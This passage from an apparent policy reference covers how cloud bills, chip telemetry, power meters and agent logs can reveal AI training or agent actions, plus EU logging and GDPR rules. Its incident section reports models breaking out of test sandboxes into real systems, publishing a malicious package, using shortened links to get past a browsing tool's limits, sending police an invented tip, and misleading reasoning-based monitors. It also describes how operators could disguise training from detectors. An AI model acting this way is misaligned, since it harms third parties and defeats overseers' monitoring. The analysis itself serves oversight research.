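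10,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

If the customer spent all of it on training one model, that is about three times the EU threshold.

The bill supplies the first two numbers and the chip's specifications supply the third. Utilisation is the uncertain one, because it depends on how well the customer's software works. For the same 10,000 chips over the same 90 days, the result changes as follows:

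| Utilisation | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 × 10^25 | Below |
| 13% | 1.0 × 10^25 | About equal |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Above |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| 100% | 7.7 × 10^25 | Above |

The uncertainty hardly matters for this customer. A developer that paid for 10,000 chips and used only 13% of their speed would waste a lot of money, so a regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation based on the invoice. With 3,000 chips, the invoice would not show whether the developer had passed the threshold, because the total would fall just below it at 40% utilisation and exceed it at 50%.

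The row for 100% utilisation can clear a customer, because no software can make a chip exceed its peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, this customer apparently could not have reached the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. But the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a customer who trained that way would cross the threshold at about 65% utilisation. An investigator who wants to rule out a crossing should therefore use the chip's peak speed in its fastest number format.

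Even experts' figures vary a good deal. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 with the peak speed above. Their figure implies a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. A regulator using one peak speed and a developer using the other could honestly disagree about whether a cluster of 45,000 chips had reached 10^26 operations in 90 days.

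The new export rule has a far lower threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", counted within one data centre or across several linked ones. This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. Records kept for the export rule would therefore cover many customers too small to fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

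Billing totals also don't show how a customer divided the computing among jobs. The 3.1 × 10^25 operations could have gone into one large model, thirty smaller ones or several months of answering questions, so Heim and colleagues treat the figure as an upper limit for any single job.

This upper limit covers only the chips that one company can see. A developer could rent 5,000 chips from each of five cloud companies, or train on one company's chips for a month and then move the half-finished model to another's. This is similar to "structuring" in banking, where someone splits a large payment to keep each part below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer who trains in stages still needs many chips at each stage. Cloud companies could also examine the volume and timing of data leaving the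 building, which may show that machines elsewhere are working on the same job. Even with both methods, competing cloud companies would still need a way to compare their records.

### Usage spikes and stolen credentials

Billing records can reveal a stolen credential without any rule about scale. Suppose the pump manufacturer from the earlier example has an API key for the software that answers customer emails. The software uses 1.5 to 2.5 million tokens on a working day, nearly all between 8:00 and 18:00, and almost none at weekends. At 3:00 one Saturday, usage on the key rises to a million tokens an hour, and by Sunday night the key has used about 45 million, more than in a normal month.

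Without reading any prompts, the provider can compare each hour's usage with the same hour in previous weeks and alert the account owner when the difference is much larger than usual. The owner can make the same comparison, and has a strong reason to, because it will be billed for the usage.

A spike may have a cause other than theft, such as the manufacturer launching a new product or an engineer running ten years of old emails through the software over a weekend. The owner can clear up such cases in a minute, so a false alarm here does far less harm than one that sends a stranger's conversations to a reviewer. The method misses thieves who stay within the key's normal volume and hours, and it has no baseline for a new key. If the key belongs to a large company with erratic usage, a criminal could use it heavily without exceeding the ordinary variation.

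The same comparison could help detect some misbehaviour by AI agents. An agent that rented extra chips or started jobs nobody had asked for would add charges that no employee could account for. The comparison would not help detect harm that an agent did while using its usual number of tokens.

Thieves also use stolen cloud accounts to rent chips, often to mine cryptocurrency. The bill shows only that somebody is using the hardware heavily, and finding out what they are using it for requires readings from the chips. In a 2019 study, Ankit Gangwal and colleagues used chip activity to look for covert mining. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites that study and applies much the same idea to the training of AI models.

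### What kind of job a chip is doing

Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes a batch of data, and the software works out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, then changes them. Working out the changes takes about twice as much computation as processing the batch. The chips' memory fills up near the start and tends to stay full. In a large run, the chips stay about equally busy for weeks and exchange a lot of data with each other, but little with the internet. Inference is more irregular because it depends on when people send requests.

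These differences affect the ordinary health readings that data centres collect anyway. Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine readings:

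- how busy the processor and its memory were, and how much memory was in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the data moving into and out of the chip.

Rahman and Tajdari gave 30-second stretches of these readings to a random forest, a method that trains many decision trees and combines their answers. The classifier used 400 trees and had to decide only whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and mistaking about 3.1% of the other work for training. It did almost as well with five seconds of readings. When they left one model of chip out of the training data and tested the classifier on that chip, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. When they disguised training as other work in ways the classifier had not encountered before, it caught most attempts overall but only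 between 43% and 87% of the hardest ones.

Collecting the readings doesn't slow the job down, whereas a more detailed tool that other researchers have used for a similar purpose makes jobs 13 to 54 times slower.

The experiment was much smaller than the workloads a monitor would have to detect. Its runs totaled about 117 chip-hours, on no more than eight chips at a time, whereas the customer in the earlier calculation uses 10,000 chip-hours every hour. If the 3.1% error rate applies to each 30-second stretch, an honest customer who runs inference on one chip for 30 days would produce 86,400 stretches, and about 2,700 of them would look like training. A monitor would therefore have to judge the month as a whole, and its accuracy would depend on whether the errors are scattered at random or concentrated in certain jobs.

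Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggest using billing records first to narrow down which customers to check. Billing records and chip readings are much more useful together than either is alone. Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 customers who aren't training anything, and a month of chip readings wrongly flags about 3% of them. Checking everyone would produce about 1,500 false reports. If only 20 of those customers rent enough chips to matter, checking just those 20 would produce fewer than one on average.

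Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics helps detection because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens, and hence more energy. Disguising the training can't remove this extra work without stopping the model from learning. This is true, but the monitor doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A busy chip draws a lot of power whatever it is doing, and someone who trains slowly, with pauses or with other work mixed in, can bring the total down to an ordinary level. The physics still makes hiding expensive, which may be enough to deter someone paying for 10,000 chips but matters less to someone with eight.

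A harder problem is whether the readings can be trusted. A cloud company can trust its own measurements because the customers who rent its chips don't control the machine that produces them. An operator that owns its hardware does control that machine, and could send an outside inspector readings recorded during last week's inference instead of current ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that against such an operator their method depends on hardware protected so that nobody can alter the readings on the chip, swap them on the way to the inspector or replace the program that evaluates them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the view that current GPUs provide few readings that an outsider can trust, and tests whether the timing of small calculations and memory operations could reveal how heavily someone is using a chip. These signals are cruder than the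 chip maker's own counters but can be observed without them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, as developers get more out of models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and as adapting existing models becomes more powerful. A dangerous capability could then come from a job that looks like inference, or from a training run too small to attract attention. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, already mixes the two, because the model generates large numbers of answers between updates. Even if a classifier labeled every part of such a job correctly, a regulator could still be unsure whether to count the whole job as training or inference.

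### Energy reports and power meters

Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database each year. According to a summary that Heim and colleagues quote, the reports cover installed power, energy consumption, data traffic in and out, data stored and processed, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat and use of renewable energy. The EU collects this data to compare how efficiently data centres use energy, and doesn't require operators to report what the computing was for.

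An annual energy total can't show whether a data centre was training a model or answering customers' questions. For example, two halls with identical chips might each draw 7 megawatts at full load. The first trains a model at full load for 90 days and then sits idle. The second answers customers' questions all year at about a quarter of full load. Ignoring what idle chips draw, each uses about 15,100 megawatt-hours, so both report the same energy consumption. Their traffic figures might differ, since the second hall sends out answers all year, but most data centres do many kinds of work at once and report combined totals. The reports could help a government find large sites it didn't know about, or notice that one has tripled its consumption, but an inspector would then have to find out what the site was doing.

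More frequent readings contain information that the total loses. In large-scale training, thousands of chips typically work on a step together, exchange results and then begin the next step, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Serving customers produces no such pattern because their requests arrive at scattered times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find this beat with one meter for the entire facility. The beat drifts because steps vary slightly in length, so the method uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable path of a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In simulations where the operator claimed to be running inference and made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is close to the best any method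 could achieve on the same data.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second to detect training. It needs more than two readings per cycle to register the repeating pattern that training steps produce in power use, and a meter that reports every 15 minutes would average hundreds of steps into a single number. Two readings a second add up to about 63 million a year, compared with one annual total in the EU database. The European reports could not be reanalysed later to find training, because operators never had to submit the detailed readings.

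Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways an operator might hide training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step so much that the beat disappears. In its strongest form, this concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the variation also increased the computing needed to train a model to the same standard by between 93% and 267%.

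These are good results, but the power data was simulated. A real site has other tenants and cooling equipment that switches on and off, so the results need testing in an actual building before a treaty relies on them. The overhead of hiding was measured on small models and might differ for large ones.

Measurements on real hardware exist for a single chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that used a probe to measure the current flowing to an NVIDIA H200. The probe took ten million readings a second across 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The step in which the software updates the model made training especially easy to recognise. After the classifier was trained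 further on disguised examples, it caught at least 99% of training workloads under three of four new disguises.

The main advantage of outside meters over a chip's own readings is that the inspector can own the meter. An operator can falsify what a chip reports, but to falsify the reading of a sealed meter on the supply cable, it has to change how much electricity the building uses. This makes outside meters attractive for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. For a cloud company that wants to know what its own tenants are doing, ordinary chip readings are cheaper and already available.

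### What usage records cannot show

Together, these records can show who rented the chips, provided the account is in the customer's real name. They can also put a limit on how much computing the customer did, usually to within a factor of about two, and indicate whether the job was training, though less reliably the harder the customer tries to hide it. For rules about large training runs, this is most of the information a regulator needs to decide where to start investigating.

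These readings cannot show whether a particular answer helped someone carry out an attack. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter, and writes a 1,000-token answer. That takes roughly 2 × 10^14 operations, or half a second on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The training run in the earlier calculation was about 150 billion times larger. Like a token count, the half-second would look the same whether or not the answer was harmful. The readings also don't show which customer used that time, since a service usually answers many customers at once on the same chips.

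The volume of use is not a good guide to harm either. Many of the heaviest users are businesses doing routine work, and an attacker may need only a few useful answers.

The privacy problem is also different, because the customers who rent thousands of chips are companies, and they mostly want to protect commercial information, such as how large their next model is, when training started and how efficiently their software runs. The bill alone would be valuable to a rival. Chip readings can reveal more. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues, who reconstructed the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Rahman and Tajdari call their own nine readings "privacy-preserving", which is fair for prompts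 and training data, but a developer might not want a competitor to have the readings.

The regulation behind the EU's energy database also treats the figures for individual data centres as commercially confidential, and the public gets only aggregates. A safety regulator that wanted the individual figures would therefore argue mostly with companies about trade secrets, and much less with individuals about privacy. Household smart meter data and telephone bills, by contrast, show how particular people live, and EU law has a specific rule on what phone companies may do with billing data.

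These records still contain some personal data. Identity checks collect passports, home addresses and the names of owners. A freelance programmer's bill records one person's working hours, and so does an entry that an employer has broken down by user. Rules that apply only to customers with hundreds or thousands of chips would exclude nearly all of these people. But a cloud company that checked every customer, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreigners, would collect personal details from many people who could never train a dangerous model.

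## Security logs, agent traces and legally required event records

An AI agent can send emails, change files and submit web forms, so anyone investigating a complaint about one needs to know what it did and who allowed it. Security teams log sign-ins, file access, network connections and changes to permissions, mainly to trace intruders. Developers keep agent traces to work out why a task failed. Both kinds of record help an investigator, but neither is meant to establish whether an agent had permission for a particular action.

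### Whose name is on the action

Security logs record activity by account. When an employee lets an agent use her email and files, the agent often works through her account, and the mail server records its messages as hers. An investigator with only that log couldn't tell whether she wrote a message herself, approved it, or didn't know it had been sent.

A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability as separate principles. The separation makes sense because even a complete record misleads an investigator if the name on it is wrong.

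General advice to keep more logs doesn't settle what they should contain. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, recommends "comprehensive logging" and continuous monitoring of agents' decisions and use of tools, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. In practice, people tend to record what helps them with their own work. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects and found that developers commonly log how well a model performs but not measures of its fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers of all 85 projects had shown some interest in those principles in their code or discussions.

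### One email, step by step

Suppose a sales assistant at the pump manufacturer from the earlier examples asks an agent to tell the customers on an order that it will arrive two weeks late. The agent emails 14 people and attaches a revised schedule. One recipient left the project last year and now works for a competitor. The schedule also has a second tab containing another customer's prices, and that customer complains three weeks later.

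A debugging trace of the task might contain five steps:

1. At 10:02:11, the agent receives a request in conversation 7f3a.
2. At 10:02:14, it opens the order file. The step succeeds in 0.4 seconds.
3. At 10:02:19, it searches the contact list and gets 14 results.
4. At 10:02:31, it calls the email tool with 14 addresses and one attachment. The mail server accepts the message.
5. At 10:02:33, it reports that it has informed the customers.

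This is a good trace for a developer. It shows that every step worked, and the timings would show where a slow task got stuck, but the investigator has other questions.

| Question | What the debugging trace shows | Where else the answer may be |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send the email, and when? | Yes, at 10:02:31 | The mail server's log |
| Who received it? | The 14 addresses, if the trace stores the details of tool calls | The mail server's log |
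| What did it contain? | Nothing, unless someone switched on recording of text | The sender's mailbox |
| Who asked for it? | A conversation identifier | Sign-in logs that link the conversation to a person |
| Did the request cover all 14 people? | The number of search results, but not why they counted as customers | The assistant's memory, the order records |
| Did company policy allow the attachment to leave? | Nothing | The policy and permission settings in force that day |
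| Did anyone approve the email before it went? | Nothing, unless approval was a step in the software | Possibly nowhere |
| Who can withdraw or correct it? | Nothing | The mail administrator, if anyone |

Most of the gaps concern authority, and filling them would take little data. The log would need to record the permission the agent relied on, the version of the policy that applied, and who approved the message and when, but not the email itself. Recording all text would show what the agent sent, but it would also store the contents of every other email the agent handled, and the investigator still wouldn't know whether the agent was allowed to share the schedule.

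Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also use a sent message as an example in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They write that a tool history may show that the message went out, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it, whether it included private data or who can retract it. They studied 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each one described the means of controlling an agent and answering for what it does.

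Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring. Only six clearly placed a check before a consequential action, and four described a checker independent of the agent. Two described a way to undo or repair the damage, and one described a way for people to challenge what had happened. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve debugging first. Traces can contain everything developers need to reproduce failures and evaluators need to score tasks, and still leave an affected person with no way to dispute the action.

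The counts are weaker evidence than they look. A research paper on how well an agent books flights need not describe a complaints procedure, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that companies may have controls they don't publish. They chose documents with detailed technical information instead of a representative sample, and they don't report having a second person independently check the coding. But the 17 documents that weren't research papers had much the same gap. Nine clearly described traces, but only one clearly described a check before the action, and none clearly described a way to repair the damage.

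Shi and DiFranzo suggest closing the gap with one record for each action, which would have a single identifier and different views for different readers. They don't want companies to keep everything, because full traces can expose employees' work, passwords and private files to people who don't need them. In the email example, the developer would see the tool calls. The customer whose prices leaked would see only that an agent had sent the prices to 14 people, which company was responsible, and where to ask for a correction.

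The effect of incomplete logs on investigations is hard to measure in real incidents. Lim (2026) simulated it in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, and the simulation diagnosed 0% of failures with no logs of inputs and outputs, 37.4% with partial logs and 78.6% with complete ones. A program invented all the payment disputes and counted a failure as diagnosed when the simulated evidence was sufficient to reconstruct it. Better logs therefore helped partly by design, and the percentages don't predict how a real investigation would go.

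### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or identifies them remotely by their faces. An office agent that sends emails isn't high-risk unless a company uses it for one of the Act's listed purposes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to one of three purposes: identifying when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, helping its provider monitor it after sale, or helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified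 the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but only for logs under their control. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The Act uses "provider" more broadly than this reference does. A firm that builds recruitment software on another company's language model is the provider of the recruitment system and is responsible for meeting the high-risk rules. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a firm depends on the model company for much of the technical information it needs to show compliance. The firm can log each CV it submits and each score it gets back, but not what happened inside the model, and it may not learn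 that the model has changed. The model company's copy of the text may be gone after 30 days, so the firm has to keep its own record for the full six months.

Compliance specialists have started to turn Article 12's general wording into checklists. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checks for a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier, any risk flags, and a link to the version of the system that produced the output. This is more specific than the Act is for most systems. These fields would fill several gaps in an ordinary trace, and the reference to the input needn't be a full copy of it. But the list has no field for the permission behind an action or for who approved it, so a company could pass this check and still be unable to show on whose authority its agent acted.

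ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on AI system logging, is meant to supply some of the missing detail. It was still a draft in 2025. That year, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting standards were late. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. It moved their start date to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, the AI Act doesn't require companies to keep these logs, although other laws may.

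### Months before anyone looked

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their older records, and each found break-ins it had missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In the tests, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access, and in six runs it broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

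In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious.

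Similarly, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's discovery of it to mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

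A fourth disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less harmful incidents in which models ran commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a browsing tool. Shortened links make investigation harder because a log of requested addresses may show only the short link, which could have stopped working by the time anyone checks where it led.

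In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote in an online form that it might have seen someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

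| Incident | Date | When the company found it | Delay before discovery | When the affected organisation was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | At least 182 days | By September 9 |
| Earliest break-in from Anthropic's July report | April 2026 | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | Notice sent July 27 |
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | About 58 days | September 10 |
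| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | July 18 | Within about two months | Up to about two months | After about two months |

Under a rule that deleted all transcripts after 30 days, the evidence of both sets of break-ins at Anthropic would have been gone before anyone searched for it. The Medicare transcript would have expired on July 18, three days before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The record of the false tip would probably have gone too. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short for the January incident, since a record from that month could lawfully have disappeared by the end of July. (The Act wouldn't necessarily have applied, because it exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.)

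Anthropic found three of these incidents within a day of starting to look, so the delays don't show that such incidents take months to detect. If it had run the same search every month, it could have caught the April break-in with 30 days of records. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that monitoring the test logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. Because both companies kept their logs for a long time, they could still find the incidents after failing to look earlier.

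That second chance would still be needed even if searches were frequent. People who knew what they were looking for missed the January incident when they first searched, and Anthropic found it only because the transcripts still existed a few weeks later.

Keeping records also doesn't prevent slow notification. Of the 84 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's notice, about 58 passed before the access was discovered and 26 afterwards. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. It sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, read it the next day, took four more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare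 breach* (2026) also reports delays within the government.

### Reading the same transcript again

Full transcripts allowed Anthropic to correct its own account. In July, the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this mainly on the reasoning that the models wrote while they worked. In September, it withdrew that explanation and accepted that it had been too quick to treat this reasoning as proof of what the models believed.

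The correction concerned Claude Mythos 5. During its test, the model had published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from different points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the transcript without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise the signs of a real system.

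A list of tool calls would have been enough to discover that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package. The researchers needed the complete text and the same model version to repeat the experiment on why it did so. Investigators have a much stronger case for keeping content here than in the email example, where most of the missing facts were about permission.

The reasoning in a trace can mislead monitoring software as well as people. Anthropic tested several new monitors on the old transcripts. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. But a set of monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic could run this test on a real attack only because it had kept the transcript.

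According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now also runs a classifier during tests that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works as intended, future reviews should depend less on someone rereading transcripts months later.

### A laboratory's tests and its customers' work

Every discovery described here came from a laboratory's records of its own tests, training or internal use. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on separate machines with no access to customer data. The wider search covered test runs, training environments and logs from helper agents, so a program was mostly reading text written by other programs. A search of 481 million customer conversations, nearly all of them harmless, would cover people's illnesses, legal disputes and business plans.

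Internal records contain personal data too. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and the transcripts presumably contain some of it. The company's users may never have dealt with Anthropic. Records of internal use also include what employees asked Claude to do, so employees have some of the same reasons for concern as the engineer who asked an agent about her settlement offer. A laboratory can deal with much of this by removing the stolen data and limiting who can open employees' sessions, and it can keep the rest of the records.

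Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to outside scrutiny of these records than privacy. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly because they asked and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and question staff about confidential matters only because Anthropic agreed to it, initially for eight weeks.

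On this evidence, a laboratory should keep transcripts of its own tests for at least a year. That would have covered every incident in the table, with little effect on anyone's privacy. The evidence doesn't justify keeping customers' conversations for a year. The break-ins happened in tests where the model had instructions to attack something and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it has an interest in saying so. The false tip came from a fairly ordinary task on a web page, so customers' agents probably do similar things from time to time, though laboratory tests can't show how often.

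Customer records are also harder to piece together than those of the false tip, where Anthropic had written the instructions, run the model and kept the trace. Anthropic could therefore see that it had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It needed the police only to learn that they had marked the tip as spam and had not passed it on for investigation.

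For the pump manufacturer's email, the model provider may have the prompts, the manufacturer has the permission settings and the mail log, and 14 recipients have the message. Even if the provider kept every prompt for a year, it would not know whether the sales assistant was allowed to share the schedule. The manufacturer is better placed to keep that record. It could store the permission and approval for every action, and store the text only for actions that are hard to undo. But the sales assistant would then have to trust her employer with a detailed history of her work, and her employer may be less careful with it than the provider would be.

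## The legal test for using records for a new purpose

To help it answer complaints, an employer may log how its staff use an AI agent. It may later want to search the same log for misuse. In Europe, whether it can depends mostly on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR has no article on AI safety monitoring, so anyone who wants to reuse a log has to work through general questions, starting with whether the log is about people at all.

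### Is it personal data?

The GDPR covers information about a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining records. An IP address usually counts, and so does the usage history of an API key that only one employee holds. The pump manufacturer's monthly token total describes a company, so the GDPR doesn't cover it, but a freelance programmer's total is personal data. A chip's temperature becomes personal data only if someone links it to a customer who is an individual.

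Prompts often describe people other than the user. When the engineer asked an agent about her exit terms, she included her manager's proposal, so the prompt contained some of her manager's personal data.

Records with codes in place of names are harder to classify. Suppose a provider gives an auditor 5,000 flagged sessions and replaces each account name with a random number. The provider can still match numbers to names, so the sessions remain personal data for the provider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that such data is not automatically personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The European Commission then proposed a similar rule for the GDPR, under which information would be personal only if its current holder could identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The member states want to keep the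 existing definition and add standards for replacing names with codes, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. If the auditor's sessions included the text of the conversations, some users would probably be identifiable under either definition.

### Who decides what the data is for?

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for the controller and follows its instructions. For people in most of Europe who use ChatGPT for personal use, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the controller. When a business uses the API, the business is the controller and OpenAI is its processor.

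A processor may not search its customer's data for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), the contract that sets out these roles, deals with this by listing "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things OpenAI does on the customer's behalf. On paper, the pump manufacturer has therefore instructed OpenAI to check the manufacturer's own prompts for abuse.

The controller is whoever actually makes the decisions, regardless of the contract's labels. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means for itself counts as a controller for that use. The manufacturer didn't write OpenAI's rules on misuse, choose the classifier or set the threshold for an alert. It is plausible that the manufacturer instructed the monitoring when the monitoring protects it, for example by catching a thief who is using its key. This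 is much less plausible when a provider uses the same prompts to improve a classifier for all its customers, or passes its findings to a government.

A provider that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis, must tell the people concerned what it is doing, and must respond if they object or ask for their data. The manufacturer is then disclosing its customers' emails to another controller and must justify that disclosure.

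These duties matter to people who have no contract with the provider. Suppose a buyer's email to the manufacturer is in a flagged conversation. Under the 2024 addendum, OpenAI passes the buyer's questions to the manufacturer and doesn't answer them without written authorisation. The manufacturer may not know that the conversation was flagged. Providers would be more honest if they declared themselves controllers for safety monitoring from the start, although business customers would then lose some of their say over the extent of the monitoring.

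### What was the original purpose, and is the new one compatible?

An organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly. If a later use has the same purpose, the compatibility test does not apply, so providers have an incentive to list many purposes. OpenAI's European policy names the prevention of misuse, including by monitoring any content that users submit, so searching ChatGPT conversations for misuse is arguably not a new purpose. However, regulators have long regarded a phrase such as "IT security" on its own as usually too vague to count as a purpose.

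If the purpose is new, the organisation can ask for consent or rely on a law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. Otherwise, the organisation has to use the five factors in Article 6(4) to assess whether the new purpose is compatible.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied these factors to a copied customer database in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually shortened to *Digi*. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" got into Digi's data on around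 322,000 people and sent the company a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000.

Digi's customers gave their data to sign contracts and receive a service. Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose because it kept the data accessible during repairs. The Court assessed the copy as a tool for testing and fixing errors, which is a different purpose but could be a compatible one. The table compares the Court's reasoning with a harder case, in which an AI provider searches saved chats for misuse.

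| Factor | Digi's test database | A search of saved chats for misuse |
|---|---|---|
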